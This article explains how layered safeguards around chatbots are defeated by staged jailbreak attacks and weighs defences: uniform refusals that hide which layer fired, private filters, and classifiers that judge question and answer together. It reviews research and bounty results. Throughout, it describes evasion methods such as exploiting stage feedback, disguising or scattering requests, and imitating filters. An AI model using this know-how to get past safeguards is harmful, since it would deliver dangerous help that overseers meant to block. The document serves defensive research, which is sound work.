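# Defences against staged attacks on AI safeguards: consistency checks, shared-context monitoring and independent classifiers

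## How layered safeguards work and what a staged attack exploits

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about chemistry, biology and computer security, and a few people would use the answers for violence. Developers train the models to refuse such requests. Users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get past this training, so the leading developers increasingly add further checks around the model. A safeguard pipeline is a model together with the filters, monitors and refusal training that stand between a request and the answer the user sees. A staged attack defeats the parts of a pipeline one after another and combines the results. Researchers have proposed several designs to defend against such attacks. Each uses more computing or turns away some honest users, and showing that it also makes the attacker's work harder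 requires separate evidence.

### One request, from start to finish

The usual pipeline has three parts: input filters, a model trained to decline harmful requests, and output filters. This list comes from *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a summary of work at the research organisation FAR.AI.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical. The request goes first to an input classifier, a separate model that scores the request alone for harm. If the score is high, the pipeline blocks the request before it reaches the main model. Otherwise, the main model either refuses, as it is trained to do, or writes an answer. An output classifier then scores the answer alone, and the user receives it only if that score is low.

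Write p(x) for the input classifier's score for a request x, q(y) for the output classifier's score for an answer y, and τ₁ and τ₂ for the two thresholds that the developer picks. The pipeline releases y if and only if

p(x) < τ₁ and q(y) < τ₂.

Refusal training needs no separate condition because when the model refuses, y is the refusal, which gets a low score and reaches the user. A harmful answer reaches the user only when the request scores below τ₁, the model complies, and the answer scores below τ₂.

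Chatbots complicate this a little because they show an answer while the model is still writing it, and nobody can take back what the user has already read. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier built at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. After every token (a word or a piece of one), the classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The pipeline stops the answer as soon as an estimate crosses the threshold, so the second condition in effect applies to the highest score so far. In Anthropic's tests, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one tester's apparent complete success turned out to depend on that error.

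Some developers also act after the fact. In September 2026, OpenAI listed offline detection and threat disruption alongside refusals and classifiers as safeguards for its Astra model.

### Thresholds and honest users

Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more honest users, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put a commercial scoring model called Jev in front of a small open model and sent it 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, the harmless ones from a benchmark designed to catch excessive caution. The harmless question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, while a harmful one about sniping a local politician scored 0.47, so any threshold low enough to block the second would also block the first.

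| Setting | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter, threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Input filter, threshold 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% |

The middle column somewhat overstates the harm because it counts every answer that was not a refusal. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered answers and judged six safe. The column also covers plain requests from fixed benchmarks, made without any attempt to get past the filter.

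The right-hand column is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. Better engineering can shrink the overlap, but there is a theoretical reason to doubt that it can eliminate the overlap entirely. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, when any string of text is a possible output, an exact filter exists only if a computer can decide whether any given output is forbidden. Idealised policies that judge an output by its truth, or by what it does when run, don't meet that condition, so somebody has to choose which kinds of error to accept.

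A safeguard can be tuned by capping either missed attacks or false refusals. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) caps the share of missed attacks and serves honest users as well as it can within that limit. Sharma and colleagues instead capped false refusals, allowing an increase of no more than half a percentage point on one set of real multi-turn conversations, and chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks. When attacks improve, a cap on misses leads to more honest users being turned away, while a cap on refusals leads to more harmful answers without ordinary users noticing any change.

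Anthropic first made its classifiers much less likely to block harmless requests, then made them more cautious again for a more capable model. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to outside testers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. Their later version added 0.38 percentage points of refusals, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that flagged 0.05% of traffic. In July 2026, Anthropic explained that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, and that it had made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch. It again chose a wider margin for the successor, Fable 5.1, because of the model's cyber capabilities, though with fewer false refusals than Fable 5 had at launch. When a Fable 5 classifier fires, Anthropic sends the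 request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, so a user whose harmless request is flagged may still get an answer.

### The argument for layers

Defence in depth began as a military strategy of yielding ground to slow an attacker. Nuclear regulators adopted the name for protecting reactors with several independent and redundant barriers. In the 1990s, chemical engineers quantified a similar idea by assigning each protective layer a probability of failing when needed, and they counted a layer only if it was independent of the others.

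Suppose a language model has three layers of safeguards, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, all three layers miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of attacks, or 0.1%. But if the layers miss exactly the same attacks, the pipeline misses 10%, and two of the layers add no protection. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes the product of the miss rates as the special case of zero correlation.

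A layer also has to be placed where it can catch the attack. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) illustrate this in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* with invented but plausible rates. For attacks typed directly into the chat, the model stops 60%, the input classifier 70% and the output filter 50%, so 6% get past all three. For attacks hidden in a document that the system looks up itself, the model alone lets through 80%, and adding the input classifier only reduces that to 76%, because the classifier never receives the document.

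Every layer blocks some honest users' requests. Three layers that each block 1% of harmless requests together block nearly 3% if their errors are independent, and the actual rate can be higher than such calculations predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards and set every one that had a threshold to block just 1% of ordinary instructions. The safeguards' individual refusal rates on harmless test prompts predicted that the whole stack would refuse 60% of them, but it refused 83%. Layers also need computing power, adding 23.7% to what the model itself uses in a system reported by Sharma and colleagues, which is why *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, weighs security, efficiency and usefulness together.

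The evidence that a second layer helps is mixed. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their testers' prompts against four configurations. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, a low figure probably because the testers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them through. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The last layer therefore stopped three quarters of the harmful answers that the others had let through, at least when the prompts were not adapted to each configuration. Cognetti and Krishnamachari gained much less from a second layer. They had Jev review the answers to requests with middling scores, and it blocked 13, of which six were safe. When they retuned the simple input filter to the same false refusal rate as their original two-stage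 design, the filter performed better. A retuned two-stage design did slightly better still, but not on prompts they had excluded from the tuning.

### What a staged attack exploits

Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the chance that a single attempt beats every layer at once, but a staged attack can work on one layer at a time. Suppose each new wording has one chance in ten of getting past any given layer. Beating three independent layers at once then takes 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who can beat one layer, keep what worked, and move on to the next needs only about ten tries per layer, or 30 in all, because the tries add instead of multiplying. This works even if the layers are fully independent, provided the partial solutions still work when combined. FAR.AI's experiment shows that this can happen in practice. A staged attack succeeded on 71% of the requests in a test set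 where conventional attacks had succeeded on none.

An attacker who works on one layer at a time has to know which layer blocked the last attempt. Any sign of this, such as a differently worded or quicker refusal, is stage feedback. McKenzie and colleagues recommend that every refusal take the same form and the same time. They also recommend that developers keep their production filters strictly separate from publicly available models, so that attackers have nothing similar to practise on.

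Staged attacks also work because each layer receives only part of the exchange. The input classifier scores only the request, and the output classifier scores only the answer. When Cunningham and colleagues retested Anthropic's earlier pipeline, they found attacks that scattered a harmful request through innocent material, and others that produced answers which looked harmless to anyone who had not read the request. An exchange classifier addresses this by scoring the answer, as the model writes it, together with the request. If the system also takes actions, a consistency check can compare them with the request and the answer. An attacker can also use separate conversations for a decomposition attack, which splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. A classifier that judges one request at a time cannot detect the larger task. Detecting it requires a stateful monitor, which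 uses evidence from earlier requests to judge later ones, and if the attacker spreads the parts over several accounts, it also requires a way to link those accounts.

Finally, the layers may share weaknesses, so that one disguise gets past two of them and the attacker needs one fewer stage. Darapaneni and colleagues give two examples. In one, a judge model comes from the same model family as the model it judges, and the same input can fool both. In the other, two classifiers both fail to parse Telugu written in Latin script. Safeguards have correlated failures when they miss the same attacks more often than they would by chance. To counter this, defenders can combine detectors that work differently, such as a text classifier and an activation probe (a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations instead of its text), and then measure whether the detectors miss different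 attacks.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Writers on layered safeguards call layers independent in at least three senses:

- The attacker cannot test one layer alone.
- The layers make different errors.
- The layers have different training data or different inputs.

Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the classifiers' errors are unrelated, and neither of the other properties guarantees that. If a developer used two copies of one classifier and hid all stage feedback, an attacker could not test either copy alone, but both would miss the same attacks. Two classifiers with unrelated errors are still open to the 30-try attack if every refusal reveals which classifier produced it.

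Different training data is the property developers can most easily arrange, but it may not be enough to make safeguards fail independently. Apart from two probes, the trained safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack share no training data. However, they all wrap the same model, and an input that disrupts the model's usual caution may well disrupt a probe and a likelihood filter at the same time, which developers would need to measure. Safeguards with much in common can also catch each other's misses. The two classifiers in the pipeline that Sharma and colleagues opened to testers came from the same base model and the same written rules, yet the output classifier caught most of what the input classifier had missed. This may be because one read the request and the other read the answer.

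### What an attack costs

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Attack cost is what the attacker spends or loses to succeed: queries, hours of work, computing, money, answer quality and banned accounts.

An attacker's chance of eventually succeeding can be much higher than the success rate per try. Suppose an attack works on 0.5% of tries and, for simplicity, that the tries are independent. An attacker who can make 500 tries has a 92% chance of at least one success. If the provider bans the account after 20 tries, that chance falls to about 10%, although the success rate per try is unchanged. A table of success rates per try would therefore show no benefit from a defence that only penalises failed tries.

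Hours and queries are the most direct measures of an attacker's effort. Testers sent Anthropic's earlier pipeline 695,000 queries and found 13 serious ways through it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Four of these worked on every test question, and the testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Money is harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, but that shows what a defender was willing to pay and only loosely indicates what an attacker would have to spend. A bigger computing budget does not always make an attack more successful. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a guard classifier let through 3% under one automated attack and 19% under another that used a thirtieth of the search budget. The relevant figure is the time, money or computing needed for the least demanding attack anyone can find.

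Disguising a request can make the model's answer worse, which is easy to overlook because a degraded answer still counts as a successful attack. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer hard science questions under two of the disguises that attackers had used. Its accuracy was 74.2% without a disguise, 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. An attacker who needs correct instructions and cannot check them gains little from the worse disguise, but the gap between the two suggests that somebody will find one that reduces accuracy less.

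The quality of each answer matters most in long tasks. Sharma and colleagues sketch a process of many steps in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the score of their most successful tester. The chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is then 0.6%. They offer this as an illustration and say that the steps in a real process would not be independent or equally hard. The example still explains why developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain. Each study sets its own threshold for what counts as one. Sharma and colleagues required answers to all ten of their questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, while Cunningham and colleagues' count of 13 serious vulnerabilities required answers to only more than five of eight questions, so the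 hours of work in the two tests are not directly comparable.

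## Hiding which layer refused a request

FAR.AI ran its staged-attack study with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers built a pipeline from openly available models and then broke it one part at a time. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes the study and ends with advice to developers on how to hinder similar attacks. It was published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026.

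Part of the advice is to hide which layer blocked a request. Developers can make all refusals look alike by having the main model write them, even when a classifier made the decision. They can make refusals take equally long by running every stage of the pipeline, even after one has flagged the request.

The remaining measures are meant to stop attackers from practising elsewhere, which the researchers consider harder. Developers should not release their safeguard models or close relatives of them openly, or use them in public moderation services, which score any text a customer sends. They should also make the safeguards unlike anything an attacker can download by training them on private data or starting from an unreleased model.

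### What stage feedback is worth

An attacker who can tell which layer refused a request can work on one layer at a time, so the tries needed for each layer add instead of multiplying. If one candidate disguise in 100 passes each of two layers, finding a disguise for each layer separately takes about 100 + 100 = 200 tries. If all refusals look the same, the attacker can't tell a candidate that passed the first layer and failed at the second from one that failed immediately. The attacker then has to get past both layers in the same try, which happens once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 tries.

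If a share p of candidates passes each of k layers, an attacker needs about k/p tries when they can see which layer refused each candidate, and about 1/pᵏ when they can't. If p is 1%, a third layer would add 100 tries with this feedback and would raise the total to a million without it.

This arithmetic assumes that the parts do not interfere with each other. If only one in five of the disguises that beat the second layer still works once the attacker adds the disguise for the first, the informed search takes about 600 tries and the blind one 50,000. Both attackers do worse, but feedback is still very valuable. In the extreme case, where every change to the second part might also change whether the first part works, the attacker would have to find both at once even with feedback, so hiding which layer refused would gain the defender nothing.

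McKenzie and colleagues did find some interference between the parts of their attack. The combined attack got fewer harmful answers out of the unguarded model than an ordinary attack did, and their four finished combinations did not all work equally well, although each part had worked well on its own.

The example also favours the defender by assuming that the blind attacker has had no practice. If practice on a similar pipeline raises the share of candidates that pass each layer from one in 100 to one in ten, a blind search takes only 100 tries, fewer than the informed attacker needed without practice. Hiding which layer refused a request therefore protects much less if the attacker can obtain filters similar to the developer's.

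Wi-Fi Protected Setup, which lets a device join a home router's network with an eight-digit PIN, had the same flaw. CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) explains that the router's reply to a wrong PIN revealed whether the first four digits were right. The last digit is a checksum calculated from the others, so only 10 million PINs are possible. Guessing the two halves separately reduced the search to at most 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 attempts.

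Many routers also had no limit on wrong guesses. The manufacturer Technicolor locked its devices for five minutes after five failures, and in its own test a full search of the PINs still took only about 189 hours. Without the leaky reply, a full search would have needed 10 million attempts, which would have taken nearly 20 years at the same rate. The reply had mostly undone a reasonable defence, and the same could happen to a chatbot provider that bans accounts after repeated flags but reveals which layer refused each request. The router is a simpler case than any language model, though, because the halves of a PIN cannot interfere with each other and a guess is either right or wrong.

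### What the experiment measured

The guarded model was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The researchers built the filters by prompting another open model, Gemma 2, with instructions and a few examples. They tested the pipeline on ClearHarm, a set of weapons questions that have no innocent use, and counted an attack as successful only if a judging model gave the answer top marks for being specific and convincing.

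| Attack | Information about the target pipeline | Computing to prepare | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | None used | Not comparable | 0% |
| Staged attack on the pipeline itself | Which layer blocked each request | 507 GPU-hours | 71% |
| Staged attack prepared on a stand-in | Checks on single components, to choose candidates | 15 GPU-hours | 33% |

The experiment was not a controlled test of concealment, so the drop in attack success from 71% to 33% cannot be attributed to hiding the layer alone. The attack on the real target used about 34 times as much computing, and its 71% is the best result from four finished candidates. The attack that reached 33% had a different advantage, because its designers could read the stand-in classifiers' exact scores. The two attacks also used different training questions and search settings.

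The transferred attack wasn't fully blind either. To save time, the researchers chose the best candidates by testing them against single components of the target, which an outsider could not do if the pipeline hid its stages. They say testing combinations against the whole pipeline would also work in theory, but they did not try it. A fully blind attacker might therefore do worse than 33%, while one who spent 500 GPU-hours on the stand-in might do better. A controlled test would run the same attack on the same pipeline with the same budget, once with labelled refusals and once without.

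In FAR.AI's own, more confident summary, McKenzie and colleagues call stage feedback "critical" to the attack's effectiveness. That is true of the attack as they built it, since it used the feedback to find the disguises for both classifiers, though not to get past the model's own refusals. The experiment does not show how much success would remain if the same attackers lost the feedback.

Other features of the set-up affect how well the results apply to commercial systems. The researchers set the thresholds so that each pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate they describe as impractically high. A real developer would have to loosen such filters considerably, and they would then stop fewer attacks. However, commercial classifiers have had far more specialised training, and some check an answer while the model is still writing it. McKenzie and colleagues expect their transferred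 attack to fail against such classifiers, so the 33% is weak evidence of how Anthropic's pipeline would perform.

Researchers found weaknesses in two commercial systems, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, by attacking their components separately. Anthropic labelled the component that had blocked a request to Opus 4. OpenAI did not label it for GPT-5, but the researchers could infer which component was responsible by comparing successive requests, so removing the label would not have been enough to hide it.

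Even if a developer perfectly hides which layer refused a request, an attacker still learns whether the request got through. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reports an automated attack that needed only to know whether each request was flagged. It took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's input classifier, on accounts exempt from bans. The attack used the classifier's own decisions, so the result does not show what would happen if the model's refusals looked identical to the classifier's. The queries cost only a few hundred dollars. On a normal account, the main obstacle would have been the large number of flags, if the developer was watching for repeated probing.

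### What developers disclose today

In November 2026, 16 months after FAR.AI published its advice, the largest developers still labelled refusals in the programming interfaces (APIs) that other companies use to build products on their models.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three refusal formats: a special stop code when a classifier intervenes, an error code when the input fails a validation check, and ordinary text when the model itself refuses. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the stop code usually comes with the policy area that triggered the classifier, such as "cyber" or "bio". The response also includes a count of the tokens written so far, which shows whether the model had begun to answer. An attacker can thus tell whether a classifier or the model refused, which topic triggered the classifier, and roughly when it intervened. If Anthropic hands the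 request to another model, the response names that model.

OpenAI's error codes can indicate which layer refused a request. In August 2025, a user on its developer forum asked *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* and posted a GPT-5 error with the code "invalid_prompt". In the accompanying message, OpenAI attributed the error to the prompt, which suggests that a check on the request triggered it. The code was still in use in July 2026, when OpenAI reported a fault involving it in *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026). OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes another code, "cyber_policy". Customers whose data OpenAI does not retain can receive this code for a single suspicious request, sometimes partway through an answer.

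Google comes closest to following the advice, but only partly. In the interface described in Google's *Safety settings*, the code "safety" can mean that a filter blocked either the request or the answer. But three other codes, including one for suspected jailbreaks, come with a message that begins "Input blocked". Another Google interface always distinguishes blocked requests from blocked answers. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a field that Google fills in only when it blocks the request, and *Process blocked responses* shows that a blocked answer produces a different pattern.

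The companies provide the labels because their paying customers want to know why a request failed, so none of this proves that the companies weighed the advice and rejected it.

### Response time

Making the text of refusals uniform is easy, but their timing can still reveal which layer refused. An input classifier can reject a request before the main model has written anything, so its refusals arrive sooner. If the pipeline always runs every stage, a refusal takes about as long whether the input or the output classifier caused it. But the model's own refusals are quick because they are short, whereas an answer that the output classifier rejects may have taken half a minute to write. A long wait followed by a one-line refusal therefore still suggests that the model complied and a classifier blocked its answer. To hide that as well, the developer would have to delay short refusals too.

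Streaming makes it even harder to hide which layer refused a request. If an answer stops partway through, the attacker knows that the request passed the input classifier and that the model was willing to answer. Holding back every answer until all the checks are finished would prevent this, but it makes all users wait. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a selective version, in which OpenAI may delay streaming an answer to a user it suspects while it runs additional checks. This stops the user from seeing part of a harmful answer, but a user who notices the delay may learn that OpenAI has become suspicious.

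Work on a different timing leak suggests how strict a solution has to be. To save computation, providers store intermediate results from earlier prompts and reuse them when a new prompt begins the same way. The reply then starts sooner, so a stranger can infer that somebody else recently sent that text. *Isonomy* (2026) aims to give the first token of each reply the same distribution of arrival times as it would have had with nothing stored. It also requires reported usage, billing and rate limits to match. By that standard, equal response times would achieve little at Anthropic as long as a refused request shows zero output tokens. Anthropic's billing also leaks information, because it charges for refusals before any output in the "bio" category but not in the "cyber" category.

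*Mirage* (2026) proposes a way to hide the same leak with less computation, in which the provider keeps reusing the stored results but delays the reply. A safeguard pipeline could similarly stop at the first flag and wait a plausible time before replying. But nobody knows how long the unwritten answer would have taken, so the developer would have to draw the delay from the times of similar requests. An attacker who repeats a request often enough could look for a mismatch.

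Running every stage may be affordable because only flagged requests need the extra work. The recent Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues described flagged 0.05% of traffic. If the answers to those requests were of ordinary length, finishing them would add about 0.05% to the computing bill. The cost would rise during an attack, when the pipeline might have to write hundreds of thousands of answers and then discard them. Charging for refused requests would pass some of that cost to the attacker. Anthropic already bills for some early refusals and says it does so to disrupt large-scale attempts.

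### Keeping the filters private

A developer that follows the rest of the advice has to withhold some useful information. OpenAI, for example, offers customers a free moderation service, and its *Safety best practices* says that they can also request moderation scores along with a model's answer. If the service closely resembles the filters around OpenAI's own models, an attacker can practise on it and see a score each time, which is far more informative than a refusal.

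Smaller companies often have only the filters that larger companies release publicly, so they can't keep their filters secret. McKenzie and colleagues recommend training a released filter further on private data, but the new version may still share weaknesses with the original. An attacker may also be able to identify the original filter. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) describes tests for whether a system uses a particular filter, or one derived from it, on its inputs or outputs.

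An attacker can learn to imitate a filter from its decisions, even if the filter has never been public. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports training imitations of the filters of three commercial systems, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, using only the systems' inputs and outputs. Keeping a filter private therefore only delays attackers, and the length of the delay depends on how many queries a good imitation needs and whether anyone notices them.

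### Is this security by obscurity?

Security engineers distrust defences that work only while attackers don't know about them. Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, holds that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Hiding how a safeguard pipeline works seems to violate that principle, and the history of computing gives reason to doubt that it would stay hidden. McKenzie and colleagues themselves point out that researchers have broken implementations of strong encryption by measuring response times.

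Uniform refusals survive this objection fairly well. A developer could announce that it runs every stage and always gives the same refusal without revealing to attackers which layer had stopped them. The Wi-Fi standard was also public, but its fault was in the router's reply. A router that answered only "wrong PIN" would have made the search about 900 times longer without hiding anything about the design.

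Private filters are harder to defend on these grounds. A router's owner knows that only one of 10 million PINs is correct, but nobody knows how many disguises get past a given classifier. A disguise that works on one classifier may also work on related ones, as the 33% result suggests. Keeping a classifier's weights secret therefore doesn't give the calculable protection that a secret key does, and neither measure fixes the classifier's blind spots.

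A prudent developer would measure a pipeline's strength with the concealment switched off, so that testers can see which layer blocked each request, and would base its safety claims on the results. Concealment would then be an additional margin that those claims don't depend on. McKenzie and colleagues consider an even harsher case, in which the attacker can run each component separately. They say this is unrealistic for the target itself, but that attackers may have that kind of access to a similar pipeline.

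### What honest users and researchers lose

The user on OpenAI's forum was puzzled even after being told in an error message that the prompt was at fault, and a uniform refusal would have left out even that. People in this position need to know whether to reword the request, appeal or report a bug. OpenAI asks users whom it has repeatedly blocked by mistake to quote the exact safety message when they contact support, which would be useless if everyone received the same one. A random reference number on each refusal would solve much of the problem, because support staff, but not attackers, could look up the reason. It would not help a company whose software must decide within a second how to handle a refusal.

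The developer could make some of those decisions instead. Anthropic can already choose a substitute model based on the policy area and retry the request on the customer's behalf, and it could do so without telling the customer the area. But customers reasonably expect to know which model wrote the answer they are paying for, and a change of model reveals that a classifier fired.

Hiding the layer would harm outside testers more. UK AISI's evaluation software records the policy area when Anthropic's classifiers decline a request. Without such labels, testers could not tell whether the model or a classifier had refused, so they could not tell whether the classifier added any protection. Public comparisons such as FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), could still report what it costs to break a whole system, but it would be harder to explain why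 one system took longer to break than another.

Developers could give approved testers accounts that still show which layer refused a request. As a precedent, Davies and colleagues worked on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The developers would decide who got these accounts, and other researchers would see only what an attacker sees.

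## Judging the answer together with the question

Concealment makes a pipeline's weak points harder to find but doesn't repair them. One weak point is a filter that checks only the request or only the answer, because some requests and answers are harmful only in combination. Anthropic began with a pair of such filters and a year later replaced them with one classifier that checks the request and answer together.

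### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues published a way of training filters from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of household chemicals and forbid help with purifying restricted ones. A language model without safety training wrote examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They also included harmless requests from contractors to reduce false refusals. When a new danger appears, a developer can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

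The researchers trained an input classifier to check requests and an output classifier to check answers. They foresaw that an attacker might get the model to answer in a code that a filter couldn't interpret from the answer alone, so they trained the input classifier to block requests that tried to set up such a code. If the input classifier missed such a request, the output classifier had little chance of recognising the answer as harmful.

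In automated tests, an improved version of the system stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model's own training stopped 14%. The system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic pointed out was not statistically significant. But the sample was only 5,000 conversations, so the difference came to about 19 refusals. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

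Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight test questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Unlike a real attacker, they had an automatic grader that told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and they faced classifiers that Anthropic left unchanged all week. Some of the most successful attempts replaced harmful words with innocent ones, a sign of the weakness that later tests confirmed.

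### What separate filters cannot detect

In those later tests, attackers got past the pair of classifiers either by scattering a harmful request through innocent text or by getting an answer that meant nothing without the question. Training cannot fully fix the second problem. An output classifier calculates its score q(y) from the answer y alone, so identical answers always get identical scores. "Heat the second ingredient gently, then strain it" could be advice on making soup or on making a poison. A threshold low enough to block the sentence in one conversation will block it in the other. The input classifier receives the question, but the attacker has disguised that too, and the two classifiers never combine their information.

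Cunningham and colleagues point out that many disguised answers, including those in standard computer encodings, can be understood without the question. A better output classifier could learn to recognise these. A filter needs to read the question and answer together only when the question contains the key to the disguise.

### Scoring the exchange as it unfolds

Cunningham and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, replaced the two filters with a single exchange classifier. It works in four steps:

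1. The classifier scores the request before the main model starts to answer. If the score is too high, the pipeline blocks the request.
2. The main model writes a small batch of tokens.
3. The classifier scores the request again, now together with everything the model has written so far.
4. If the new score crosses the threshold, the pipeline stops the answer. Otherwise the model writes another batch, and the classifier scores the longer text.

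Write e(x, y₁…yₜ) for the score of request x together with the first t tokens of the answer. The answer continues only as long as

e(x, y₁…yₜ) < τ

at every check so far, beginning with t = 0, when there is only the request. The advice about the second ingredient can now get a low score after a question about soup and a high one after a question about poison.

Reprocessing a long request for every batch would take a lot of computation, so the system stores the intermediate results of its first pass and reuses them. Because the answer is checked in batches, the developer has to either hold back each batch until its score is ready or accept that a user may see a few harmful words before the answer stops.

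The same procedure helps against a request scattered through a long text. The model has to reassemble the pieces before it can respond, and it often writes out the reassembled request at the start of its answer, so a request that passed the first check may fail the second or third. Cunningham and colleagues found that their ordinary input classifier could already judge exchanges this way, so they used it as the exchange classifier without special training.

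With this change, a staged attack no longer has to defeat a separate output classifier. However, the disguise that gets the request past the first check now has to keep working until the answer ends, which is harder because evidence against it accumulates.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack both designs. The testers had to find a single method that would get a guarded model to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The largest bounties were between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

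Language models graded the answers using a procedure that Sharma and colleagues had developed. A model without safeguards first answers each question, and the key details in its answers become a rubric. A grader then counts how many of those details appear in the answer a tester obtained. The answer counts as harmful if it earns at least half the marks of the unguarded model. A method that succeeds on more than five of the eight questions is a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that succeeds on all eight is a universal jailbreak.

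| | Separate filters | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Testers' queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Queries per high-risk vulnerability | 53,000 | 113,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find a universal jailbreak | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Computing for the safeguards | 1 | 1.5 |
| Refusals in ordinary traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |

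The testers found a little under half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per query in the exchange classifier as in the old pair. Anthropic summarised this as cutting successful jailbreaking attempts "by more than half".

The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues do not report a significance test, but a simple one is possible. If both designs were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier, which received about a quarter of all queries, would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four by chance. The same calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the exchange classifier's true rate of about a twentieth to about double the old design's rate. This understates the uncertainty, because it treats the discoveries as independent, and testers who have found one vulnerability may well go on to find another like it.

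The difference is very small for universal jailbreaks, the most worrying kind. The testers found one per 174,000 queries with the separate filters and one per 226,000 with the exchange classifier. One more discovery against the exchange classifier would have given it the worse rate. The 100 hours figure is also one tester's own estimate for one attack, so it is weak evidence of how long the next would take.

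Results from Anthropic's later systems strengthen the case somewhat. Two successors also judged the whole exchange, though they used a first screen to save computing. Testers found six more high-risk vulnerabilities in 767,000 queries to these systems. Adding these to the exchange classifier's results gives eight in 993,000. If all the designs were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about one time in 22. But Anthropic had also changed the classifiers' underlying models, half of the questions and the way it paid testers, so something other than context may explain the improvement.

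### What else changed between the tests

Apart from context, the most important difference between the two designs was the size of the model that read the answers. The older system used Claude Haiku 3.5 for its input classifier and a smaller model for its output classifier. In the new system, a classifier built from Haiku 3.5 read the answers too. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers catch more jailbreaks, so some of the gain may come from using a more capable model to read the answers rather than from showing it the question. A fairer comparison would include an output classifier of the same size that received only the answer, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report one.

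The guarded models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier tests had shown that the classifiers contributed far more to the system's strength than the model's own training did. Opus 4 may have been better at refusing than Sonnet 3.7, which would have made the exchange classifier look better than it was, but it may also have been better at giving a useful answer despite a confusing disguise, which would have had the opposite effect.

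The way Anthropic counted queries adds another uncertainty. To exclude people using the free access for other purposes, it counted only queries from users whose requests the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time. This is sensible, but it makes the count depend on the classifier being tested. A classifier that blocked more of the same traffic would add more users to the count and so seem to have withstood more attacks.

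When Sharma and colleagues examined the best attacks on their prototype, they found that testers had mostly exploited the grading rubric. Some had rephrased the questions until they were nearly harmless, and others had obtained very long answers that earned marks because of their length. The same could have happened here, so the scores may overstate how useful some of the 15 vulnerabilities would be to a real attacker.

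The 50% increase in computing applies only to the safeguards and comes from using the larger model on the answers. If the old filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model, as in the system of Sharma and colleagues, the exchange classifier would add about 36%. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies used different models. Anthropic considered the increase large enough to start looking at once for arrangements that needed less computing.

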